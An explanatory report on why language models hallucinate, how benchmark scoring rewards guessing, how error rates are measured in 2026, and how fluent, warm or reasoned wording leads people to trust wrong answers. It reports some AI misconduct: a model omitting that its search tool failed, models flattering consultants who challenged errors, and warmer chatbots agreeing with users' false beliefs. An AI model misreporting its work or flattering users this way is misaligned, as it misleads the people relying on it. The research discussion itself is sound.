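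The link between errors of judgment and false statements is useful because researchers have studied such errors in machines for decades, and each known cause of them is also a cause of false statements. One cause is a model poorly suited to the task. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Models receive text in chunks such as D/EEP/SEE/K, so they don't process the letters directly. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. Another cause is false training text, which a model may reproduce.

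Better reasoning fixes errors in counting letters, but it can't work out a person's birthday, because birthdays follow no pattern. For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues estimate the error rate from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The share of facts seen only once matters because it can be used to estimate how many future questions will be about facts the model has never seen, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, 20 of which belong to species seen only once. Turing's method estimates that about 20% of future sightings will be of new species. Likewise, if a fifth of the birthday statements in the training text are about people who appear only once, about a fifth of similar future questions will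 be about people who don't appear at all. A calibrated model answers those questions about as often as the training text would, and almost every answer is wrong because the model never saw the fact, rather than because it forgot it. The full theorem subtracts corrections of about 2 percentage points for a calibrated model trained on 100 million such examples.

The estimate generalizes a result by Kalai and Vempala in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Their result holds regardless of the model's design or how clean its data is. *Innovation* (2026) explains that this earlier result treats as a "fact" anything the source of the training text might contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it writes something absent from Wikipedia, even if it is true. The 2025 paper instead divides statements into valid ones and errors, and assumes that the training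 text contains only valid ones. Since real text also contains errors, real models should do worse than the formula suggests.

Even so, hallucination is not inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it uses a database of known answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem applies to calibrated base models, and people mostly use models that have had further training.

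### How grading rewards guessing

That further training, called post-training, turns a base model into an assistant, and it could teach the model to abstain when it is likely to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages abstaining. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess never scores lower than an abstention.

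Suppose model A answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and abstains on the other 30. Model B is identical except that it guesses on those 30 and gets 6 right. If a benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, B scores 76 and A scores 70, even though B gave 24 false answers. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine graded this way.

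They propose telling the model, in each question, to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2 here, but its own formula gives 3.) A model with a 60% chance of being right then expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain.

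| Confidence required (t) | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score from answering at 60% | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

With a penalty of 3, model A keeps its 70 points and model B drops to 4.

Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated in the instructions because the right penalty depends on the use. A wrong film recommendation, for example, does less harm than a wrong dose. If the threshold is hidden, a cautious model does best on some tests and a bold one on others. With the threshold stated, a single model could adapt to it and do well on all of them. They also want the main benchmarks changed, since a few special hallucination tests can't outweigh the many that reward guessing.

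The arithmetic is sound, but how much hallucination it explains is less certain. Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk that shares its title with the paper he co-wrote, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The paper doesn't compare a model trained with penalties to one trained without them. It reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning (training on rewards for good outputs) and worse calibration afterwards. This fits the argument but doesn't show that grading was the cause. Post-training also reduces some errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

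Some benchmarks now penalize false answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics from areas such as law, health and software. Its net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones and doesn't penalize abstention, which is the same as setting t at 0.5. The company behind it, Artificial Analysis, also runs a test of legal work that gives no credit to a document containing a serious hallucination, however good the rest is. That is stricter than before, but a model still scores no worse by submitting such a document than by submitting an empty page.

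### What search and abstention repair

Many agents can search the web or a company's files and add the relevant passages to the model's input, so that the model can take the answer from a document. One page with the right date is enough, even if the training text rarely mentioned it. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucination.

A model that has learned to guess will still guess if a search finds nothing useful. Searching also doesn't help with counting letters. Even when the search returns the right document, the model can misreport it. Researchers call a conflict with the supplied text a faithfulness error and a conflict with real-world facts a factuality error. If a model accurately summarizes an outdated returns policy, it misinforms the customer by making a factuality error, not a faithfulness error.

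The search tool can also break. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a document on the model's safety tests, describes tasks that needed search while search was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed to mention this in its final message ten times as often as Astra did. A user who received such a message could easily think the answer came from the web.

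Abstention helps with questions that the model is likely to get wrong whatever it looks up. It can't catch errors to which the model assigns a high probability, such as widespread misconceptions. It also withholds right answers. If a model abstains on 100 questions, 60 of which it would have answered correctly, the user avoids 40 false answers and loses 60 true ones. Abstaining is then worthwhile only if a false answer does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a true one does good.

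*PhantomBench* (2026) tested models on concepts that don't exist. Llama 3.1 8B invented an answer in 7.3% of cases and Gemma 3 in 73.3%. But models that abstained more on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones, so part of their apparent caution was a general reluctance to answer. Across the main models, the error rate was 16.2% when they were asked whether a concept exists and 33.4% when they were asked what it means. A question about meaning assumes that the concept exists, and the models often accepted that assumption.

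Answering more questions can increase both right and wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions in AA-Omniscience and got 67.2% right, compared with 65.4% for Claude Fable 5. Its wrong answers also rose, from about 22% to about 24% of all questions, which cancelled out the gain in the net score.

The trade-off isn't fixed, because a model can also get better at choosing which questions to abstain on, a skill called discrimination in people. OpenAI's models seem to have improved in this way between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that among questions the models didn't answer correctly, including those they abstained on, the share with a wrong answer fell from 92% to 51%, with no loss of accuracy.

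### Error rates in late 2026

The current AA-Omniscience results come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version that removed questions that had become too easy. The Astra figures below date from September, and two of them come from OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. BrowseComp tests the ability to find obscure information on the web.

| Model | Test | Search allowed | What the percentage counts | Result |
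|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | No | Wrong answers, out of all questions | about 12% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | No | Wrong answers, out of questions not answered correctly | about 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | No | Wrong answers, out of questions not answered correctly | 4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | AA-Omniscience, earlier version | No | Wrong answers, out of questions not answered correctly | 51% |
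| GPT-6 Astra | BrowseComp | Yes | Questions not answered correctly | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark | Not relevant | Apparently, misleading claims about the model's own abilities | 4.2% |

Fable 5.2 had an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, which is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. It therefore answered 12% of all questions wrongly, and those wrong answers make up about 57% of the questions it didn't get right. Artificial Analysis calls the 57% figure the "hallucination rate", and a reader who took it to mean that Fable is wrong more than half the time would overestimate its share of wrong answers by a factor of almost five.

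A model can also get a low rate on this measure by answering very few questions. The third-lowest rate belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, and in September the lowest, 1%, belonged to another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, according to Artificial Analysis. Gemini 4 is much stronger, but it also gives up right answers by declining questions. Fable 5.2, at different reasoning settings, has the three highest net scores, the lowest of which is 64. Gemini 4, with a rate of 4%, would have beaten 64 if it had answered more than about 65% of the questions correctly, so its accuracy must be lower than that, compared with Fable's 79%. Which model is better depends on how much harm an error does. If each wrong answer lost 3 points instead of 1, Fable's score would fall to about 43, and Gemini 4 would match it by answering only half the questions correctly.

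Astra's 4.2% and 51% differ mainly because they measure different things. The 4.2% comes from an internal test that OpenAI lists under alignment, and the accompanying text is about false claims the model makes about its own capabilities. The Next Web (2026) reported only that Astra's "hallucination rate" had fallen from 12.2% to 4.2%, which most readers would take to mean errors about the world. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, found that OpenAI changed the figure from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day. OpenAI said such results vary by a few percentage points between runs. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card didn't give the number of test items.

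Even within one test, the error rate depends heavily on the denominator. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the model's scores on ECLeKTic, a set of questions in several languages, as 12.1% wrong and 55.2% "Unsure". If the remaining 32.7% were right, the model was wrong on 12% of all questions, 18% of the questions it didn't get right, or 27% of the questions it actually answered. Someone who has just received an answer probably cares most about the last figure.

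The error rate also depends on whether you count claims or responses. AIgazine reports that in OpenAI's tests of the older GPT-5.2, 0.8% of individual claims were wrong but 5.8% of responses contained a major error. These figures are compatible. If each claim independently has a 0.8% chance of being wrong, a response with seven or eight claims will contain an error about 6% of the time.

Tests also use different kinds of questions. AA-Omniscience uses hard specialist questions. In its system card, OpenAI uses real conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, and warns that error rates there will be much higher than in ordinary use. Anthropic tests separately for factual errors, errors in other languages, questions with false premises, and hallucinations about the user's input. Automatic grading adds noise, since it can mark a right answer wrong if the wording isn't in the answer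 key. Comparing two models therefore makes sense only on the same version of the same test, with the same access to search. The GPT-5.2 figures are the closest to a rate for everyday use, because the prompts imitated ordinary ChatGPT conversations, but the model is several generations old.

### Whether errors are becoming rarer but harder to notice

In May 2026, Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reported that AI tools might be hallucinating less, but that users miss the remaining false answers because they are written in polished, confident language. If so, a model that hallucinates less could put users at more risk.

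There is good evidence that errors are becoming rarer, at least on tests. When AA-Omniscience appeared in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Artificial Analysis recorded a top net score of 33 by April 2026, and the top score reached 44 in September. Fable 5.2 now scores 67 on a version without the easiest questions. Its wrong answers make up about 12% of the total, half the share of Fable 5.1. OpenAI found that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations that users had flagged.

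The evidence that errors are harder to notice is much weaker. Axios cites three studies, but judging by its descriptions, none compares how easily people spot errors from older and newer models. In a study from the Yale School of Medicine, first-year medical students used AI drafts to revise their clinical notes, and the drafts often left out important details, such as how long a symptom had lasted. A missing detail is plausibly harder to notice than a false one, but the study doesn't show that omissions have become more common.

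In a Harvard study, when consultants from Boston Consulting Group challenged answers they thought were wrong, the model responded with flattery and other kinds of persuasion. The consultants had already noticed a possible error, so the study is about whether they could hold on to their doubts. A March 2026 paper found that service workers failed to check AI output mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. That finding is about workplaces and would apply to obvious errors as well as subtle ones. Axios also mentions a book about AI and truth that contained invented quotes, and an AI reporter who lost his job for publishing invented quotes. Both cases show that knowledgeable people miss errors, but not that they miss more than they used to.

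A direct test would be to give people the same time to check answers from an older and a newer model, and count the errors they catch. Even without this test, there is reason to expect part of the claim to be true. If developers remove obvious errors faster than subtle ones, the remaining errors will be harder to notice on average, although no single error has become harder to spot.

Suppose an older agent makes 10 errors in 100 answers, 6 obvious and 4 subtle, and its user catches only the obvious ones. A newer agent makes 4 errors, 1 obvious and 3 subtle. The share of errors the user misses rises from 40% to 75%, but the number falls from 4 to 3, so the user is slightly better off. If errors become so rare that the user stops checking, however, all 4 go unnoticed, as many as with the older agent.

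## How wording makes a wrong answer believable

Most people who miss an error in a polished answer have nothing to compare the answer with. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, describes asking Claude to summarize a paper about using poetry to discuss environmental change. The summary reported that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper contains no such figure and didn't study memory. Illingworth caught the error only because he had co-written the paper. He thinks an exact figure like 27% makes a sentence "feel checked".

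Anyone else would have had to judge the summary by how it was written. Researchers have tested several features readers may take as signs of competence, including smooth sentences, a conversational manner, length and visible reasoning.

### Why people treat wording as evidence

How a person words an explanation is often decent evidence of whether they know the subject. Someone who explains a pension rule smoothly, applies it to the listener's own case and shows the steps usually knows the rule, because all of that is hard to fake. Suppose 90% of people who know the rule can explain it fluently, and 30% of people who don't can bluff just as well. A listener who starts out 50% sure that the speaker knows the rule should be 75% sure after a fluent explanation (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3)).

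Suppose an agent's answers are fluent 99% of the time when they are right and 98% of the time when they are wrong. By the same calculation, hearing a fluent answer raises the listener's confidence that it is right from 50% to 50.3%, so fluency is almost no evidence. In *On trusting chatbots*, the philosopher Magnus surveys the strategies people use to decide whether to believe familiar sources, and argues that chatbots present a novel challenge. Judging by fluency is a good example of a strategy that works on people but fails on an agent.

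Fluency can be a reasonable way to choose between sources. A garbled email is more likely to be a scam than a well-written one, and a model too small to write good sentences probably gets more facts wrong as well. But fluency is a poor way to choose between two answers from the same agent, which is the choice that matters once someone has settled on an agent to run their computer.

### Fluent and wrong against curt and right

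Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* describes research by the Dutch university's communication scientists in which users rated an eloquent chatbot that gave wrong information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers.

At least two patterns of ratings would produce the same tie, so we can't conclude from the tie that the users didn't notice the errors. The scores below are invented, on a scale from 1 to 7.

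| | Fluent and right | Fluent and wrong | Curt and right | Curt and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency makes up for errors | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Fluency hides errors | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

In the top row, readers take off a point for errors whether the text is fluent or curt, and add a point for fluency. In the bottom row, they notice errors only when the text is curt. In both rows, the fluent, wrong chatbot gets the same rating as the curt, right one. If fluency had raised the ratings and errors had made no difference in either style, the fluent chatbot would have been rated higher.

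Readers in the top row might still refuse to act on the wrong answer, because they have noticed that something is off even though they like the chatbot, whereas readers in the bottom row would have no reason to refuse. Either way, the tie is a warning for companies that judge their chatbots by user ratings, since better prose could cancel out the drop in ratings from more errors. Part of the effect may come from length, because curt answers are usually short.

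### A conversational manner

A fluent answer can read like an encyclopedia entry or like a helpful acquaintance talking. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether a conversational style makes false health information more credible. They told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person chose a question from a list, received an answer containing false information from either a highly conversational assistant or a less conversational one, and then rated the chatbot's credibility.

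The conversational version got higher credibility ratings. According to Liao and Sundar, this is because a conversational manner makes people less likely to apply what they call the negative machine heuristic, a rule of thumb that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgments or detect emotions. Sundar adds in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) that an answer addressed to a person's exact question seems tailored to them.

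One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Most adults know enough to doubt that, so ignorance alone can't explain the result. But people who find a chatbot somewhat more credible may still not believe its claim about ginger, and even a small rise from very low credibility would count as an effect.

Liao and Sundar also varied how the assistant helped people check its answers. One group got no help. Another saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. The third group had to click a button that checked the answer before continuing. The fourth could choose whether to click it, and nearly half did. The icon alone didn't lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked the button.

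People who choose to check may already have been more doubtful, so their doubt may have caused the click rather than resulted from it. The compulsory button avoids this problem because everyone assigned to it had to click, but McVerry reports one combined result for everyone who clicked either button. Every answer in the experiment was also false, so any feature that made people more suspicious would have looked like an improvement. The experiment can't show whether checking helps people tell true answers from false ones or would make them distrust true answers just as much.

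A warm tone also seems to be a poor guide to accuracy. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found that it made people agree more with a chatbot's incorrect answers. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute evaluated more than 400,000 responses and found that chatbots trained to sound warmer made 10 to 30% more mistakes on topics such as medical advice, and were about 40% more likely to agree with a user's false belief.

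### Length and words of confidence

Chatbots don't normally show the probability that a model assigns to its answer. Steyvers and colleagues compared this probability with how likely people thought the answer was to be correct after reading the model's explanation. Their 301 participants each saw 40 questions, either from academic and professional exams or from a trivia collection, with answers by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o.

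The models' probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the participants did, scoring between 0.75 and 0.78 on discrimination (0.5 is chance), compared with the participants' 0.6. The models had therefore computed useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but very little of it reached the reader. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right.

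In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues prompted the models to word their explanations in nine ways, combining three levels of confidence with three lengths. For a question about two carts that collide and stick together, one version began "I am sure", another "I am somewhat sure" and a third "I am not sure". GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words, and its short ones 34. Versions of the third and shortest length gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, in about nine words.

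Participants' trust closely tracked how confident the wording was, and they also believed longer explanations more. Comparing long explanations with short ones gave a Bayes factor of 25, meaning that the results were 25 times as likely if length affects confidence as if it doesn't. Comparing short explanations with bare answers gave a Bayes factor of over 100. Yet the extra words didn't help participants find the errors. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare answers, a result about four times as likely if there is no real difference between the two as if there is one.

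Reasons give a reader something to examine, but these models could supply them for wrong answers too. A longer answer also contains more claims, so it is more likely that at least one is false. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports this problem in chatbots built for political persuasion. A bot that has to produce a great many facts will run out of good ones and start using weaker ones.

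More text doesn't always increase trust. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) tested explanations from a different kind of software agent, which chooses actions based on explicit beliefs and goals. In some scenarios, people who got no explanation were more confident that the system had behaved correctly than people who got the full explanation. The paper warns that poor or overlong explanations may reduce trust. A 115-word answer to an exam question is short enough to look thorough, but a page of program logic may only look confusing.

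Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would happen if the wording matched the model's probability, so that "I am not sure" appeared only when the probability was low. They simulated this by keeping only the judgments they had already collected in which the wording happened to fit the probability. In those judgments, people's confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

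Matched wording didn't make participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate, though. Learning that an answer is doubtful helps only if a person has another way to find the right one, and these participants mostly didn't. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A warning that the model is unsure could be much more useful to someone who has the time and means to look up the answer.

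Asking a model to sound unsure can also change the content of its answer. In the long, unsure version of the cart question, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer but added a false reason to doubt it, suggesting that the two carts might be moving in different directions although they were stuck together. Some of the fall in confidence may therefore have come from invented objections rather than the tone.

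Wording matched to an answer's probability also can't be more informative than the probability itself. With a discrimination score of 0.78, if you pair a wrong answer with a right one, the wrong answer gets the higher probability in about 22 of every 100 pairs. Whenever the two fell in different bands, the wording would make the wrong answer sound more certain. Yona and colleagues reviewed published scores of this kind and put the ceiling at about 0.85.

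### Visible reasoning

Many current models write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) disputes that the trace is a record of how the model reached its answer, as readers naturally assume. It cites evidence that traces don't faithfully describe a model's computation and that the correctness of a trace is only loosely connected to the correctness of the answer. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic mostly show users a summary of the trace.

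Palod and colleagues tested how such text affects people's judgment by giving high school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from India's engineering entrance exam. The participants had studied these subjects but would struggle to solve the problems. Each saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they correctly judged as right or wrong. There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers. The other four also saw, respectively, the full trace, a summary of it, an argument for the answer written afterwards, and arguments both for and against the answer.

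| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided form helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the full trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw nothing, and no more wrong ones. Measured by the difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, the trace was as informative as the two-sided form. The summary also raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones.

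The paper's results on "false trust" support the same conclusion. False trust is the share of wrong answers among those a person judged to be right. It was highest, at 47.3%, for people who saw only the answer, compared with 41.9% for the full trace and 40.9% for the two-sided form. The paper attributes the high figure to participants' limited knowledge, but the researchers assigned people to groups at random, so every group should have had the same limits.

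The one-sided argument comes closest to persuasion without information, since it raised acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2% to 58.0%. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so even a seven-point gap could easily arise by chance. The advantage of the two-sided form could also be due to chance. It is promising but needs a larger trial.

Stronger evidence against visible reasoning is that people overestimated the accuracy of answers when they found the traces helpful. After judging each answer, participants said whether the trace had helped them understand how the AI reached it. When they said it had, they had judged 87% of the answers correct, but the published rates imply that only about 55% were. When they said it hadn't, they had judged 36% correct, and about 44% were. Answers with traces that seemed helpful were therefore only slightly more likely to be correct, but participants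 were much more likely to judge them correct. Because participants judged the answer first, deciding that it was right may have made them more generous about the trace.

People rated the one-sided argument helpful most often, at 83%, and the trace least often, at 56.5%. A different model had written the argument to defend an answer it was given, so the argument couldn't have shown how DeepSeek R1 reached that answer, though it read as if it did. Palod and colleagues suspect that training models to satisfy users makes them good at writing such text. They also cite an experiment in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones.

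### From experiments to ordinary use

Much of this evidence comes from people who were unlikely to know the right answer. Steyvers and colleagues expected most of their participants to lack the relevant expertise, and Palod and colleagues deliberately chose problems that their participants would lack the expertise to check. Someone who can't check the physics in an answer can judge it only by its wording. These experiments therefore represent a patient reading about an unfamiliar drug much better than an accountant reading about tax.

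Palod and colleagues asked people how well they knew each problem. Among those who said they couldn't solve it, judgments were right 47% of the time with the answer alone and 59% with the trace. Among those who said they already knew the answer, the figures were 80% and 64%. The second group is small, so the drop may be due to chance. But it could also be real, since a long, plausible argument might sometimes make people doubt what they knew.

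Experiments with film trivia suggest that people can believe a wrong answer even without a long argument for it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro asked people about visual details in well-known films, such as the color of the team's shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Across five experiments with 3,132 participants, people who received wrong AI advice gave a third as many correct answers as people who received no advice, and were more than twice as sure of being right, according to PCWPlus' *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek*. This comparison measures the effect of receiving advice at all, so it doesn't show how much the wording contributed.

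The stakes in these studies were low. Steyvers and colleagues paid participants a fixed fee, however carefully they answered. The people who read about ginger and chemotherapy were testing a product, not deciding on their own treatment. Palod and colleagues did pay for accuracy, but people who saw only the answers still judged just 54% of them correctly. A bonus can make people read more carefully, but it can't give them knowledge they lack, such as chemistry, so higher stakes would probably help more where people could look something up.

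Having a conversation also differs from reading a finished answer, because a user has a reason for asking, can notice when an answer doesn't fit their situation, and can ask what the agent means. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that this protects users enough. In the study, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue either for or against it. Participants could object as much as they liked, but the models arguing for the conspiracy still raised belief in it substantially. The true side had no consistent advantage, and people who heard the false side rated the model as more informative.

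Nobody instructs a model to defend its hallucinations, so this was a harder test than most users face. Later corrections also undid the effect, and telling the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened it. Costello and colleagues cite research showing that people respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones. But an invented fact can make an argument look strong, and a reader who weighs arguments sensibly will still be misled if they can't tell the fact is invented.

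The studies perhaps differ most from ordinary use in how often the models are wrong. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions that the models answered correctly between 50% and 63% of the time, and Palod and colleagues fixed accuracy at 50%. Someone who expected a chatbot to be right nine times in ten would look badly overconfident in either study, although that expectation might be reasonable in ordinary use.

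The best kind of explanation also depends on how often the agent is wrong. Suppose people accepted right and wrong answers at the rates Palod and colleagues found, but the agent was right 90 times in 100. With the answer alone, they would make about 41 mistakes, counting both right answers rejected and wrong answers accepted. With arguments for and against they would make about 34, and with the full trace about 28. The full trace would do best because most of the mistakes would be rejections of right answers, which more persuasive text reduces. People would probably accept more answers from an agent that was usually right, so these figures are only an illustration. At these rates, arguments for and against would be better than the full trace only if accepting a wrong answer were more than about nine times as bad as rejecting a right one. That could easily be the case for a question about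 a drug dose, but is unlikely for one about a restaurant's opening hours.

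## How trust changes as people meet errors

People who can't tell from an answer's wording that it is wrong may still find out later, for instance when a hotel has no record of their booking. Well-known research from before ChatGPT found that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, but also that they prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's. These two findings seem to conflict.

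### Before and after seeing mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants. In one task, people played an admissions officer and forecast how well business students had done, using data such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data. Some participants first saw the results of 15 forecasts, made by the model, themselves or both, while others saw none. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a cash bonus. The studies also used forecasts of airline passenger numbers, and in one study people chose between the model and another person.

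The model was more accurate in every study, and in the airline task people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Yet participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than participants who hadn't. In most of the studies, this was true even of participants who had seen the model outperform the human. Seeing a human's mistakes did not make participants less likely to choose the human.

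Participants who saw the model's mistakes judged it more accurately. In the first study, people who had seen no results thought 47% of the model's forecasts would fall within five percentile points of the truth. People who had seen only the model's results thought 28% would, and the true figure, inferred from the bonuses, was about 18%. But they also thought 33% of their own forecasts would be that close, when only about 14% were. Learning how often an agent is wrong can therefore lead to worse decisions if people don't also know how often they would be wrong without it.

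Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave people identical advice under different labels. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then received the same estimate, 163 pounds, either from "an algorithm" or from other people. On average they moved 45% of the way toward the algorithm's estimate and 30% of the way toward the people's. Forecasts of song rankings and romantic attraction showed the same pattern. In a later experiment, 88% of participants chose to stake their bonus on an algorithm's estimate over another participant's, and 66% chose it over their own. By contrast, a group of 70 national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source and made less accurate forecasts than laypeople when the advice came from an algorithm.

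The two findings are compatible because Logg and colleagues' participants never learned how accurate the algorithm had been. Logg and colleagues point out that people in the earlier studies who hadn't seen any results also preferred the algorithm or had no preference. People therefore tend to favor an algorithm before they see it err and turn against it afterwards. However, Logg and colleagues also cite an older experiment in which people kept preferring a computer's advice after seeing it make mistakes.

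In the algorithm aversion studies, the correct answer appeared beside each forecast, so participants could see every error. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms whose errors they don't see. People often don't notice fluent hallucinations, so they might continue to trust a conversational agent as much as they would an untested algorithm, even after long use.

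### Five conversations with an AI advisor

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Cameron Jones and colleagues tested how people's reliance on an AI advisor changes with its track record, and whether the change depends on feedback. In their first experiment, 123 undergraduates answered 30 two-choice questions about science, probability and logic, and said how sure they were. Each student then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", the language model GPT-4.5, and answered them again.

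The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. Depending on the student's group, it argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and students found out the right answer after each one. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer, and the researchers recorded how often students switched answers.

The second experiment repeated the first with 128 other students and no feedback. The third randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, and gave some of them a one-line hint instead of a conversation. It also made persuasion harder by ending with the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence. Average confidence in that answer was 95%, compared with just over 20% for the last question in the first two experiments. In the fourth experiment, 263 adults recruited online all received feedback,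 and their advisor was either GPT-5 or another participant. The table shows how often people switched to the advisor's answer after the last conversation or hint.

| Experiment and advisor | Feedback | Advisor always right before | Advisor right half the time before | Advisor always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, AI conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, AI conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
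| 3, AI conversation | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3, AI conversation | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 3, AI hint | Yes | 25% | not tested | 6% |
| 3, AI hint | No | 19% | not tested | 16% |
| 4, AI conversation | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4, human conversation | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

People who got feedback followed an advisor with a good record much more than one with a bad record, but the record made no detectable difference to people who got none. In the third experiment, the advisor that had always been wrong even persuaded 48% of people, against 38% for the other, though a gap that size could easily be chance.

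The third experiment gives stronger evidence than the first two, in which students were so unsure of their last answer that the researchers expected about 40% to switch by chance. In the third, the researchers expected only about 3% to switch by chance, but nearly half the students who had talked to an always-wrong advisor without feedback gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of.

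When students without feedback disagreed with the advisor in the first four conversations, it persuaded 81% of them if it was arguing for the right answer and 48% if it was arguing for the wrong one. The students who held out against its false claims were still no more skeptical of it in the last conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the advisor is unreliable. Similarly, someone who thinks an agent has a restaurant's closing time wrong, but never finds out, may still believe what it says about train times a minute later.

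People also resisted false claims mainly when they were confident. Across the four experiments, the AI persuaded people of true answers an estimated 1 percentage point or so more often than false ones when they were 50% sure of their own answer, but about 17 points more often when they were 90% sure. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, though, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Students who rated themselves as more expert gave more accurate first answers but were no better at resisting the AI.

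### Whether trust can also grow

Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in AI advisors and then lose it rather than gain more. In their fourth experiment, the AI persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in their first conversation, before it had any track record. That figure was 90% after four correct answers, which was not a statistically significant increase, but it fell to 55% when half of the AI's earlier answers had been wrong.

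This pattern may arise partly because a figure that starts at 83% can't rise far. The harder question in the third experiment left more room for an increase, and switching rose from 38% to 67% with feedback on a good record, about as much as it fell with feedback on a bad one (from 48% to 21%). An earlier study of AI-assisted prediction, *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), also found that feedback generally increased trust over time, although trust dropped just after the AI had done worse than the person would have done alone. People seem to trust a new AI advisor a great deal from the start, and feedback can then move their trust in either direction.

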